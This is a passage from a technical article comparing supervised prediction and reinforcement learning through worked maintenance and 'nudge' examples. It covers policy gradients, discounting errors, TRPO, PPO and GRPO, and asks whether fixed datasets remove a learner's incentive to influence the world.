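# Policy-dependent data distributions and the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised prediction

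## What do supervised prediction and reinforcement learning each optimize?

In supervised learning, an engineer collects inputs together with the correct outputs, and an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs come close to the correct ones. Image classifiers and spam filters are trained this way, as are large language models in their first stage of training, where the input is a stretch of text and the correct output is the text that came next. In reinforcement learning, the system takes actions and receives a numerical reward for their consequences, instead of being given correct outputs. The algorithm then makes the actions that preceded high reward more likely. Developers use this method to train walking robots and game-playing programs, and in the later stages of language-model training.

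Textbooks tend to distinguish supervised learning from reinforcement learning by where the data come from. A supervised learner trains on data whose distribution it does not influence, whereas a reinforcement learner's actions help determine the situations it learns from. This distinction has become more important in AI safety because some researchers hope that a system that only makes predictions would have no incentive to influence the world. Whether the distinction supports that hope depends on exactly what each kind of training optimizes.

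### Prediction on a fixed distribution

Write x for an input and y for the outcome that goes with it. The data distribution D gives the probabilities with which such pairs turn up in training. A model has adjustable parameters θ (in a neural network, the connection weights), and each setting of θ amounts to a rule for turning inputs into outputs. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a rule a policy, written π_θ, and the word fits a predictor just as well. A loss function ℓ scores each output against the outcome, with low scores being good. Supervised training looks for the θ that minimizes the expected loss,

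L(θ) = E_{(x,y)∼D} [ ℓ(π_θ(x), y) ],

where E stands for the average over pairs drawn from D. In practice the average runs over a finite set of examples.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) includes an exercise about a workshop machine. If the machine is running at the start of a week, it will break down during that week with probability 0.4 if the workshop does preventive maintenance and 0.7 if it does not. Suppose an engineer uses years of the workshop's logs to train a model that forecasts breakdowns. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. For an unmaintained machine, a forecast of 0.7 has a loss of 0.36 in a week with a breakdown and 1.20 in a week without one, for an average of 0.61. A forecast of 0.5 averages 0.69 and a forecast of 0.9 averages 0.76. The average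 loss is lowest when the forecast is 0.7, the true frequency.

This makes cross-entropy a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best only when the forecaster reports its true belief. Absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a breakdown, 0 for none), does not qualify. Under absolute error, the best forecast for an unmaintained week is 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Cross-entropy's guarantee also requires that the forecast not affect the outcome.

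D is fixed in the sense that it does not depend on θ. The foreman decided which weeks got maintenance, and a different foreman would have left a different log, but however the engineer adjusts the model, the log holds the same weeks with the same outcomes. Maintained weeks are closer to a coin toss than unmaintained ones, so even a perfect forecaster has an average loss of 0.67 on them, against 0.61 on the others. A workshop that did less maintenance would therefore be more predictable, but the engineer cannot lower the loss this way, because no setting of θ can put more unmaintained weeks into the log.

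### Next-token training on true prefixes

Language models learn to predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) distinguishes two procedures that are both called next-token prediction. In training, which uses a method called teacher forcing, the model receives the opening of an existing text, called a prefix, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the cross-entropy on the token that actually came next. That token is then added to the prefix, whatever the model predicted, and the process repeats. In generation, the program samples a token from the model's own output and feeds it back in as input, so an early error affects everything after it. Bachmann and Nagarajan calculate that with an error rate of 1 percent per token, the chance of at least one error in 200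 tokens exceeds 86 percent.

Under teacher forcing, the predicted token never becomes the next training input. Suppose the prefix is "The machine stopped because the", and texts that continue with "bearing" are much easier to predict from there on than texts that continue with "operator". Giving "bearing" more probability doesn't reduce the loss on later tokens, because the rest of the text is already fixed. The loss at this position falls only if the probabilities move closer to how often each token actually follows such a prefix. Training does encourage internal computation at early positions that helps with predictions at later ones, but this computation only helps the model predict the given text and doesn't change the text itself.

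### Acting in a Markov decision process

Now suppose the model makes maintenance decisions instead of forecasting breakdowns. The standard mathematical setting for such problems is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The policy π_θ(a|s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s.

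At the start of each week, the machine is either running or broken. A full week of operation earns $100, a week with a breakdown earns nothing, and maintenance costs $20. A broken machine must be repaired for $40, and it then fails again during the week with probability 0.4. (The original exercise lasts four weeks and also allows replacement. This simplified version lasts three weeks and always repairs a broken machine.) The only decision is whether to maintain a running machine, so θ can be a single number, the probability of maintaining it.

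An episode is one complete run of the task. Here, it starts on the first Monday with the machine running and lasts until the end of the third week. Each week's profit is a reward, and the return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode. Many applications discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is below 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes fifteen steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes seventeen. Discounting is unnecessary over three weeks.

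The state-visitation distribution d^π(s) is how often each state comes up when policy π runs. With discounting, a visit at step t counts with weight γ^t. Without it, as here, d^π(s) is simply the expected share of weeks that begin in state s. Two policies for the same machine give quite different figures:

| Policy | Chance that weeks 1, 2 and 3 begin with a running machine | d^π(running) | d^π(broken) | Expected return |
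|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always maintain (θ = 1) | 1, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.27 | $104.00 |
| Never maintain (θ = 0) | 1, 0.3, 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.40 | $78.10 |

The machine and the prices are the same in both rows, so only the policy explains why the learner sees a different number of broken machines and therefore learns from different data.

### The two objectives side by side

Let τ be an episode and G(τ) its return. The probability of an episode, p_θ(τ), is the probability of its starting state multiplied, for every step, by the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. Only the policy's probabilities depend on the parameters θ.

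| | Supervised prediction | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | minimize E_{(x,y)∼D} [ ℓ(π_θ(x), y) ] | maximize E_{τ∼p_θ} [ G(τ) ] |
| Where θ appears | inside the loss | in the distribution p_θ |
| What θ cannot change | the distribution D | the rewards and the transition probabilities |

According to *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), supervised prediction has a fixed sample distribution and a loss that changes with the predictor, while reinforcement learning has a fixed reward function and a sample distribution that changes with the policy.

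Put this way, the two objectives look more foreign to each other than they are, because the average over whole episodes sweeps every trace of θ into the distribution. Sorting the steps by state separates two roles. For an episode of T steps without discounting,

J(θ) = T · Σ_s d^{π_θ}(s) · Σ_a π_θ(a|s) r(s, a).

The inner sum is the policy's expected reward in a given state, and it corresponds to a predictor's expected loss on a given input. The factor d^{π_θ}(s) weights each state. In supervised learning, D weights the inputs and does not depend on θ. A reinforcement learner's parameters therefore appear in both the inner sum and the distribution over states.

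In the machine example, maintenance raises the expected profit of a week that begins with a running machine from $30 to $40, while a week that begins with a broken one has an expected profit of $20 either way. Switching from "never" to "always" raises the expected return by $25.90. If the mix of running and broken weeks had stayed as it was under "never", the better decisions would have added $18.10. The other $7.80 comes from the change in the mix, since a maintained machine is more often still running the following Monday. A gradient for J(θ) has to account for both effects.

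For language models, the two formulas are very similar. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, write supervised training as maximizing Σ_i log p_θ(y_i|x_i), where the dataset supplies the answer y_i to each question x_i. Reinforcement learning can use the same fixed corpus of questions, but the model generates an answer y to x_i with probability p_θ(y|x_i), an outside check assigns it a reward R(y, x_i), and training maximizes the expected reward. They describe most reinforcement learning on language models as looking like supervised learning, except that the outputs come from the model being trained.

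### On-policy data, stop-gradients and amortized inference

Data are on-policy when the current version of the model generated them. *On-Policy Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning Without On-Policy Sampling* (2023) distinguishes the behaviour policy, which collects the data, from the target policy, which training is meant to improve. If an engineer trains a maintenance policy on the foreman's old log, the foreman's habits are the behaviour policy and the data are off-policy. Many algorithms are intermediate cases because they store past episodes and learn from them repeatedly, so the data come from older versions of the same policy. These data depend on the value of θ when they were collected, and later changes to θ do not affect them.

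Training changes θ in small steps along a gradient, which lists how fast the objective changes as each parameter changes. A stop-gradient treats some quantity as constant when the gradient is calculated, even though that quantity depends on θ. Reinforcement learning often needs one for value estimates, which are a network's guesses at the return from each state. The training target for this week's estimate is this week's profit plus the network's own estimate for next week, so the estimate and its target both depend on θ. Murphy puts a stop-gradient on the target, so the update moves the estimate towards the target without also moving the target towards the estimate. The next target still changes, because it is calculated with the updated θ.

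Amortized inference uses supervised training to infer the hidden cause of an observation. Exact Bayesian inference is often too slow to repeat for every case, so a network is trained once and then reused. To make the training data, a program repeatedly draws a cause from the prior probabilities, simulates an observation from it, and stores the pair. The network learns to output probabilities for the cause given the observation. Suppose one bearing in ten is worn, and that worn bearings rattle 80 percent of the time and unworn ones 20 percent. About 31 percent of the simulated bearings that rattle are then worn, so the network minimizes cross-entropy by outputting 0.31 when it observes a rattle. This is also the Bayesian posterior probability that a rattling bearing is worn. The training pairs are synthetic, but the objective is still supervised because the prior and the simulator fix the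 data distribution and θ appears only in the loss.

### Two questions

The formulas suggest that policy-dependent data distinguishes reinforcement learning from supervised prediction. *Ranking Policy Gradient* (2019) names as a main distinction that the data distribution is static in supervised prediction and dynamic in reinforcement learning, but it also holds that most state-of-the-art reinforcement-learning algorithms have a supervised equivalent. Gammelli and colleagues count the dependence of later data on earlier actions as only one of four peculiarities of reinforcement learning, along with the lack of a teacher, the need to explore and delayed rewards. The form of the loss may also distinguish the two.

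Policy-dependent data can create an incentive to influence the world. A learner has such an incentive when changing some part of the world would improve its score, even if it never acts on that incentive. The maintenance policy has one by design, because its return is higher when the machine keeps running. The forecasting model had none while it learned from the old log. But if the workshop starts to plan its maintenance around the forecasts and keeps training the model on what follows, forecasts that lead to less maintenance could lower the loss, even though the cross-entropy formula is unchanged.

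*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) relies heavily on the difference between these objectives. It proposes a predictor with no incentive to influence outcomes through its predictions. The predictor would learn from a fixed dataset, under an objective whose only minimum is the Bayesian posterior. Released predictions would send no signal back into training, and nobody would choose between versions of the model based on what happened after release. Because the paper proposes these restrictions together, it is unclear whether the fixed dataset is the one that removes the incentive.

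## Where does a policy's effect on its own data enter the gradient?

When the maintenance policy switched from "never" to "always", $7.80 of the gain in expected return came from the machine being in working order on more Mondays. Training moves θ in small steps along the gradient, so it can take this effect of the policy on its own data into account only if the gradient includes it.

### The direct term and the distribution term

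Write d_θ(s) for the expected number of visits to state s in an episode and g_θ(s) for the policy's expected immediate reward there. The expected return is then

J(θ) = Σ_s d_θ(s) g_θ(s).

For a predictor, d_θ(s) is the probability of an input and g_θ(s) is the expected loss on it. Both factors can depend on θ, so the product rule gives a gradient with two parts:

∇J(θ) = Σ_s d_θ(s) ∇g_θ(s) + Σ_s g_θ(s) ∇d_θ(s).

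The sum containing ∇g is the direct term, which improves the outputs in each state while the data distribution stays fixed. The sum containing ∇d is the distribution term, which arises because the parameters change how often each state occurs.

On a fixed dataset, ∇d is zero for every input, and the direct term is the whole gradient. This is why the breakdown forecaster could not lower its loss by favouring the more predictable weeks. (If a published forecast can change the outcome, the same split applies and the distribution term may come back.)

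The distribution term depends only on how rewards differ between states. In an episode of fixed length, each extra visit to one state means one fewer visit to another, so the gradients ∇d_θ(s) sum to zero over states, and adding 5 to the reward in every state would leave the term unchanged. The term changes the policy only when the policy can shift visits from worse states to better ones.

In a workshop that never maintains its machine (θ = 0), running weeks come up 1.81 times per episode, and maintenance would add $10 to the expected profit of each, so the direct term is $18.10 per unit of θ. Raising θ also adds running weeks, at a rate of 0.3 per unit, and a running week earns $10 more than a broken one, so the distribution term is $3.00. (The full switch gained more than this from the changed mix, because the extra running weeks were then maintained as well.)

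### A nudge that costs now and pays later

Both terms favour maintenance, so a learner that used only the direct term would still learn to maintain the machine, just more slowly. The terms can also have opposite signs. Suppose that at the start of an episode a policy nudges some part of the world with probability p. Nudging has a reward of −0.2 and leads to a state worth 1. Not nudging has a reward of 0 and leads to a state worth 0.5, and the episode ends after that. The expected return is

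J = p(−0.2 + 1) + (1 − p)(0.5) = 0.5 + 0.3p,

so always nudging earns 0.8 and never nudging earns 0.5. With p as the parameter, the two terms are:

| State | Expected visits d | Expected reward g | d∇g | g∇d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | −0.2p | −0.2 | 0 |
| Reached by nudging | p | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Reached by not nudging | 1 − p | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Total | | | −0.2 | +0.5 |

The full gradient is +0.3, and a learner that follows it raises p until it always nudges. Without the distribution term, the gradient is −0.2 at every value of p, so the learner lowers p until it never nudges, and its return falls to 0.5. The environment still rewards influence as much as before, but this learner's updates omit that reward.

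### The policy gradient theorem

Calculating ∇d directly is usually impractical. A small change in a robot's first step alters the probability of every later position, and calculating these changes requires the environment's transition probabilities, which the learner usually does not know. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that it is not obvious how the expected return depends on θ, because changing the policy also changes the state distribution.

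In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000) solved the problem with the policy gradient theorem. Their proof uses the state value V(s), which is the expected return from state s onwards under the current policy, and the action value Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. With a discount factor γ (equal to 1 if there is no discounting), the derivation goes as follows.

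1. The value of a state is the average of its action values, V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s, a). Both factors depend on θ, so ∇V(s) = Σ_a ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a) + Σ_a π(a|s) ∇Q(s, a).

2. An action value consists of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) V(s′). The environment fixes r and P, so only V(s′) depends on θ, and ∇Q(s, a) = γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) ∇V(s′).

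3. Putting this into the first equation gives ∇V(s) = Σ_a ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a) + γ Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) ∇V(s′). The gradient at s is therefore a local contribution from the decision made in s, plus the discounted average of the gradient at the next state.

4. The same equation holds for ∇V(s′), for the state after that, and so on. Each substitution adds the local contributions of the states one step further on, weighted by the probability of reaching them and by one more factor of γ.

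5. The objective J is the value of the starting state. Collecting all the local contributions gives

∇J(θ) = Σ_s d_θ(s) Σ_a ∇π_θ(a|s) Q(s, a),

where a visit at step t counts with weight γ^t. Sutton and colleagues also proved a version for tasks that never end, where the objective is the average reward per step.

A program can estimate this formula by running the policy, without knowing the transition probabilities. The policy visits states in the right proportions, ∇π can be computed from the network, and the return that followed an action is an unbiased estimate of its Q. Since ∇π equals π∇log π, the program can multiply ∇log π(a|s) by the return that followed each action it took, then average the results. This is the older REINFORCE algorithm, which makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it.

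### Why ∇d is missing from the formula

The theorem's final formula has no ∇d term. Sutton and colleagues called this its key aspect and wrote that "the effect of policy changes on the distribution of states does not appear". The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the policy's parameters influence state visitation and state values, but that these "are not treated as explicit functions of those parameters". Policy-gradient methods still account for the policy's effect on its own data, although such wording can suggest that they ignore it.

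That conclusion is wrong. The derivation contains no approximation, so the formula equals the full gradient, including the distribution term. The effect on later states is in Q. To find it, split Q into the immediate reward and the value of the next state:

∇J(θ) = Σ_s d_θ(s) Σ_a ∇π_θ(a|s) r(s, a) + Σ_s d_θ(s) Σ_a ∇π_θ(a|s) γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) V(s′).

Because g_θ(s) is Σ_a π_θ(a|s) r(s, a), the part with r is exactly the direct term, so the part with V(s′) must equal the distribution term. The distribution term can therefore be calculated either from how the frequency of every state changes, multiplied by that state's immediate reward, or only from how each decision changes, multiplied by the value of the state it leads to.

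In the nudge example, Q is 0.8 for nudging and 0.5 for not nudging, and the gradient is their difference, 0.3. The immediate rewards contribute −0.2 − 0 = −0.2 and the next states contribute 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, which are the same two numbers as in the table.

The maintenance example takes more steps because the value of a working machine depends on how many weeks are left. If two weeks remain, a running machine is worth $53 and a broken one $46. If one week remains, they are worth $30 and $20. Maintenance raises the chance of a running machine next Monday by 0.3, so at θ = 0 its effects are:

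| Week | Chance that the machine is running | Gain from maintenance in that week | Gain in later weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10 | 0.3 × $7 = $2.10 |
| 2 | 0.3 | $10 | 0.3 × $10 = $3.00 |
| 3 | 0.51 | $10 | $0 |
| Total, weighted by chance | | $18.10 | $3.00 |

The totals match the direct and distribution terms, although this calculation never asks how θ changes the number of running weeks.

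Most programs replace Q with the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The action probabilities in a state always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. Subtracting V(s) from every action value therefore leaves the gradient unchanged and mainly reduces the noise in its estimate. With p at 0.5, the start state in the nudge example is worth 0.65, so nudging has an advantage of +0.15 and not nudging has −0.15, which still differ by 0.3.

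### What happens when an update drops part of the distribution term

Widely used algorithms leave out some of the policy's effect on its data because of how they handle discounting. In a discounted problem, the policy gradient theorem uses γ both inside Q, where it reduces the weight of rewards that come long after a decision, and in d_θ(s), where it reduces the weight of decisions that come late in the episode. With γ at 0.99, a decision at step 500 has a weight below 0.007, so the policy would learn almost nothing from the later parts of long episodes. Programmers usually keep the discount inside Q and drop the one in d_θ(s). *Classical Policy Gradient* (Thomas, Jordan and colleagues, 2019) gives a practical reason for this: keeping the discount in d_θ(s), or setting γ to 1, leads to poor performance.

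Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, a paper they corrected and clarified in October 2026, asked whether the resulting update is the gradient of any objective. They began with a lemma that rewrites the usual update as a weighted sum over states:

usual update = Σ_s w_γ(s) ∇V_γ(s), with w_γ(s) = Pr(S_0 = s) + (1 − γ) Σ_{t≥1} Pr(S_t = s).

Here S_t is the state at step t and V_γ is the discounted state value. Starting states get full weight and all later states get weight 1 − γ. In the theorem's proof, a decision k steps after a state contributes to that state's ∇V_γ with weight γ^k. A decision at step i therefore contributes once through each state up to and including the one in which it is made. It gets weight γ^i through the starting state and (1 − γ)(γ^{i−1} + … + γ + 1) = 1 − γ^i through the later ones. The total is 1 for every decision, as it should be in an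 update without the outer discount. With γ = 0.9, for example, a decision at step 2 gets 0.81 + 0.09 + 0.10 = 1.

The lemma's right-hand side looks like half of a product rule. Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, supplied the other half by showing that the undiscounted return equals Σ_s w_γ(s) V_γ(s) for every γ. It follows that

usual update = ∇J(θ) − Σ_s V_γ(s) ∇w_γ(s).

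The missing part is the policy's effect on the state weights. Thomas and colleagues had similarly concluded, from a slightly different objective, that an update without the outer discount does not properly account for how the policy changes the state distribution.

Nota's identity also shows that the split between direct and distribution terms depends on what counts as a state's score. At γ = 0, the score is the immediate reward and the weights are expected visits, which gives the split used so far. At γ = 1, the score is the entire future return and the weights are the starting distribution. The policy cannot change how episodes start, so the distribution term is zero and the direct term contains all the consequences of the policy's actions. In the nudge example, the usual update is −0.2 + 0.5γ and the part it omits is 0.5(1 − γ). They sum to 0.3 at every γ, but a learner that uses the usual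 update stops nudging if γ is below 0.4.

Nota and Thomas proved that for every γ below 1, there are tasks in which the usual update is not the gradient of any function. Their example has two decisions, each with its own parameter. The policy first chooses whether to continue or end the episode, and continues with probability σ(θ₁), where σ is the logistic function. If it continues, it earns a reward of 1 with probability σ(θ₂). The update for θ₁ is γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂), with a factor of γ because the reward comes one step later. The update for θ₂ is σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), which has no factor of γ.

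If the two components of this update were the partial derivatives of a smooth function, the derivative of the first with respect to θ₂ would equal the derivative of the second with respect to θ₁, because the order of differentiation would not matter. These derivatives are γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) and σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), which differ at every setting of the parameters unless γ is 1. So when γ is not 1, the update is not the gradient of any smooth function, even locally.

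This alone would not make the update harmful, since some useful learning rules are not gradients either. Nota and Thomas therefore constructed a task in which the update leads to the worst possible policy. One parameter sets the probability p of action 1 in every state, and γ is 0. In the first state, action 1 earns +1 and action 2 earns −1. In the second state, action 1 earns −2 and leads to a reward of +100, while action 2 earns +2 and leads to a reward of −100. Action 1 is better whether one counts only the first reward or the whole episode.

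The usual update adds the immediate effects in both states. The first state contributes +2p(1 − p) and the second −4p(1 − p), for a total of −2p(1 − p), which is negative for every p between 0 and 1. The policy therefore moves towards always taking action 2. The discounted return, which at γ = 0 is only the first reward, falls towards −1, and the undiscounted return falls towards −99, both the lowest values any policy could get. Nota and Thomas used exact expected updates, so unlucky samples did not cause this result.

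Since γ is 0, the usual update is the direct term. It leaves out the distribution term, which is +200p(1 − p) because raising p replaces a state worth −100 with one worth +100. The full gradient is +198p(1 − p), and a learner that followed it would move towards a return of +99. The missing term is a hundred times the size of the direct term here, compared with two and a half times in the nudge example.

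The example depends on the two states sharing a parameter. If each state had its own parameter, the same update would choose action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. That is bad for the total return, but it is ordinary short-sightedness. Nota and Thomas reply that neural networks routinely share parameters between states, and that similar examples exist for long tasks with γ at 0.99 or higher. They also checked eight popular algorithms in a widely used code library and found that all eight left out the outer discount. Only one of the algorithms' papers mentions this, and two contain false claims about which gradient the algorithm follows.

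Those algorithms still work well in practice, and Nota and Thomas regard the reason as an open question. Nota's partial answer is that the missing part of the gradient is at most a constant times 1 − γ, so it becomes small as γ approaches 1. If a programmer raises γ towards 1 fast enough while shrinking the learning steps, the usual update has the standard convergence guarantees for the undiscounted return. But the constant can be large in long tasks, so setting γ to 0.99 doesn't guarantee that the error is negligible.

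### Why TRPO and PPO can hold the state distribution fixed

Running a policy often takes a lot of time or computation, so programmers want to get more than one small update from each batch of episodes. Two well-known algorithms do this by optimizing a surrogate objective, a stand-in for the expected return that they can compute from a batch already collected. The states in the batch stay fixed during this optimization. This is different from the omission that ruined the learner in the nudge example, although the two look similar.

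Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), start from an exact identity that compares a new policy with the old one:

J(new) = J(old) + Σ_s d_new(s) Σ_a π_new(a|s) A_old(s, a).

The advantage A_old(s, a) is the gain in expected return from taking action a once in state s and then returning to the old policy. The expected sum of these gains along the new policy's path equals its total improvement over the old policy. This sum depends on d_new, how often the new policy visits each state, which is unknown until the policy is run. TRPO's surrogate, L(new), uses the old policy's visit frequencies, d_old, instead. At the old policy, L has the same value and gradient as the true expected return, J.

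The product rule explains why the gradients agree. Let h_θ(s) be the inner sum, the average old advantage of the new policy's actions in state s. The gradient of Σ_s d_θ(s) h_θ(s) is Σ_s d_θ(s) ∇h_θ(s) + Σ_s h_θ(s) ∇d_θ(s). When the new policy equals the old one, h_θ(s) is zero in every state, because advantages are measured relative to the old policy's average in that state. The second sum is then zero, however strongly the policy affects which states it visits. The advantages already include the value of later states, so a separate term for those states would count their value twice.

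In TRPO, Schulman and colleagues define the reward as a function of the state alone, so the choice of action doesn't affect the immediate reward. When the score is the immediate reward, the direct term is therefore zero, and the whole gradient comes from changing which states the policy visits. The surrogate still has the correct gradient, even though it holds the state distribution fixed.

The surrogate agrees less closely with the true return as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. For the workshop machine, a surrogate built from episodes without maintenance is L(θ) = 78.10 + 21.10θ. At θ = 0.1, it predicts a return of $80.21, and the true return is $80.25. At θ = 1, it predicts $99.20, and the true return is $104.00. The surrogate does not account for the extra running weeks that maintenance creates, in which the policy can maintain the machine again. Here the surrogate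 underestimates the return, but in other tasks a large step can raise the surrogate and lower the true return.

Schulman and colleagues proved a limit on the damage:

J(new) ≥ L(new) − [4εγ/(1 − γ)²] α².

In this formula, ε is the largest absolute advantage, and α is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. Halving α divides the possible error by four. But when γ is 0.99, the factor 4γ/(1 − γ)² is 39,600, so a program that subtracted the full penalty would make very small steps. TRPO instead limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This limit defines the "trust region" in its name.

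*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (PPO, 2017) uses a simpler restraint. For each recorded action, PPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio to a narrow range around 1. If the range ends at 1.2, for example, raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage by more than 20 percent doesn't increase the objective further. After a few rounds of optimization, the program runs the new policy to collect a new batch, with new states and newly estimated advantages.

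Nota and Thomas point out that their result does not apply to surrogates of this kind. A surrogate with fixed data and fixed advantages is an ordinary function with an ordinary gradient. Their proof concerns the update as the sampling policy changes.

### Small errors in long responses

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus all the tokens generated so far, and the action is the next token. Changing the probability of an early token therefore changes the distribution of every later state. Training often gives one reward for the whole response. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used descendant of PPO, the program generates several responses to the same question and labels every token of a response with that response's reward, minus the group's average and divided by the group's standard deviation. The first token's label therefore depends on how the whole response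 turned out.

The surrogate adds the tokens' changes in probability, whereas the exact calculation multiplies their probability ratios. Suppose the new policy makes the two tokens of a response 1.1 and 1.2 times as likely as before. The response is then 1.32 times as likely, but adding the two changes gives 1.30. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) calls the token-level objective a first-order approximation, which leaves out products of small changes. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the exact correction, which multiplies each token's change by the combined probability ratio of all the tokens that follow. The surrogate sets that ratio to one.

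Adding the changes in token probabilities gives nearly the same result as multiplying them when there are two tokens, but the results can differ greatly when there are thousands. If each of 4,096 tokens becomes 0.1 percent more likely, the response becomes about 60 times as likely, while adding the changes gives a factor of about 5. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) evaluated the classical guarantee at this length. It bounds the error by T(T − 1)δ, where T is the number of tokens and δ is the largest divergence between the policies at any token. If δ is 0.0001, the bound is 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1. The best of the tighter bounds they derived is 8.2 in the same example, which is still too large to guarantee any improvement. These are worst-case limits, so they don't show that the actual error is large.

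Li and colleagues also note that the two policies are rarely identical even at the start of an update. The software that generates responses rounds numbers differently from the training software, and the responses may come from a slightly older version of the model. They therefore leave a whole response out of the update if the divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold.

Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, report evidence that neglecting changes in state probabilities matters in practice. They derive the exact gradient for data from an older policy and find that each token needs two corrections, one for the changed probability of the token and one for the changed probability of reaching its state. For a language model, the state correction is the product of the probability ratios of all earlier tokens, and GRPO omits it. In their GRPO runs,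 the token ratios stayed fairly stable along a response, while the state ratios drifted further from 1 towards its end. As responses grew longer during training, the divergence between the policies increased and training eventually collapsed.

Their own method includes a dampened state correction because the exact product varies too much to use. The method improved average scores over GRPO by up to 48 percent on mathematics and 12 percent on programming, but it also changes the clipping rule, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the state correction. Still, the drift they measured is what the theory predicts when a program keeps optimizing on states that the current policy would visit in different proportions.

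### Consequences in a frozen batch

Suppose an engineer records many episodes of the nudge task, half of them with nudging, and then disconnects the policy from the environment. Each record contains the start state, the action and a numerical label. The engineer trains the policy with the TRPO surrogate, which for this batch means maximizing p times the label for nudging plus (1 − p) times the label for not nudging. If the labels are immediate rewards, the objective is −0.2p, and the policy learns not to nudge. If the labels are returns, the objective is 0.8p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.3p, and the policy learns to nudge.

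The policy cannot change the batch during this training. Every record has the same start state as its input, ∇d is zero throughout, and the objective has the same formula in both cases. When the labels are returns, training still rewards the nudge for its effects, because the environment had already responded to the recorded actions before the engineer froze the data. The same can happen when a policy learns entirely from someone else's logs.

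The breakdown forecaster's log was frozen too, but no forecast had influenced the breakdowns recorded in it. Freezing a dataset only prevents the model from changing the data while it trains. Training on that dataset can still reward influence if the labels measure the effects of the outputs they are attached to.

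## Could the loss function be the dividing line instead?

The frozen breakdown log and the frozen batch of nudge episodes also differ in what each record contains. The log contains the right answer for each week, whatever the forecaster predicts. A record from the nudge task contains a number for the action the policy took, but nothing about the other action. Many researchers distinguish supervised learning from reinforcement learning by this difference in feedback and the loss built on it. One can test this proposal by holding the data fixed, changing the loss, and checking whether an incentive to influence the world appears.

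### Feedback that scores an action

Reinforcement-learning textbooks distinguish instructive feedback, which names the correct output, from evaluative feedback, which only scores the output the learner chose. Suppose a model has to diagnose which of ten machine parts has failed. Instructive feedback is "the bearing", whatever the model guessed. Evaluative feedback after an incorrect guess is "wrong", which leaves nine candidates. The model then has to explore by trying other answers to see how they score, which a supervised learner does not need to do.

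Defining reinforcement learning by evaluative feedback handles bandit problems better than defining it by policy-dependent data. In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly chooses among the same few slot-machine levers, each with its own fixed payout rate. There is only one state, so the learner's choices can't change how often a state comes up, and the distribution term is zero. Researchers still count bandits as reinforcement learning, and the evaluative feedback definition includes them because the learner observes only the payout of the lever it pulled.

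The kind of feedback can also determine whether training works at all. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained to apply a sequence of operations to a starting state. They proved that a policy-gradient method that rewards only the correct final state learns short sequences, but that beyond a critical length the gradient at the start of training becomes exponentially small. Supervised training on every intermediate state still succeeds at those lengths. However, the comparison changes the amount of feedback as well as its kind, and reward-based training can also succeed beyond the critical length if it is given a smooth mixture of easy and hard problems. The result concerns how hard learning is, and the learner has nothing to influence under either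 method.

Others draw the line at delayed reward. Delay makes learning harder when the reward depends on several actions, usually because earlier actions changed the situation that later ones faced, which is again the policy affecting its own data. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, wrote in 1995 that the situation would be simple if each action were followed by an evaluation of "that, and only that, action". Evaluative feedback generally covers the consequences of all the system's past behaviour. A time lag alone makes no difference. An engineer could wait a week before telling the diagnostic model that its guess was wrong, and the gradient would be the same.

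The objective is the remaining candidate for the dividing line. Reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward, while supervised training usually maximizes likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the observed answers. Image classification allows a direct comparison because both objectives can use the same labelled images.

### Classifying images by trial and error

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treated classification as a one-step decision problem. The image is the state, the predicted class is the action, and the reward is 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise. The network samples a label, sometimes at random to explore, and a REINFORCE update makes that label more likely if it was correct.

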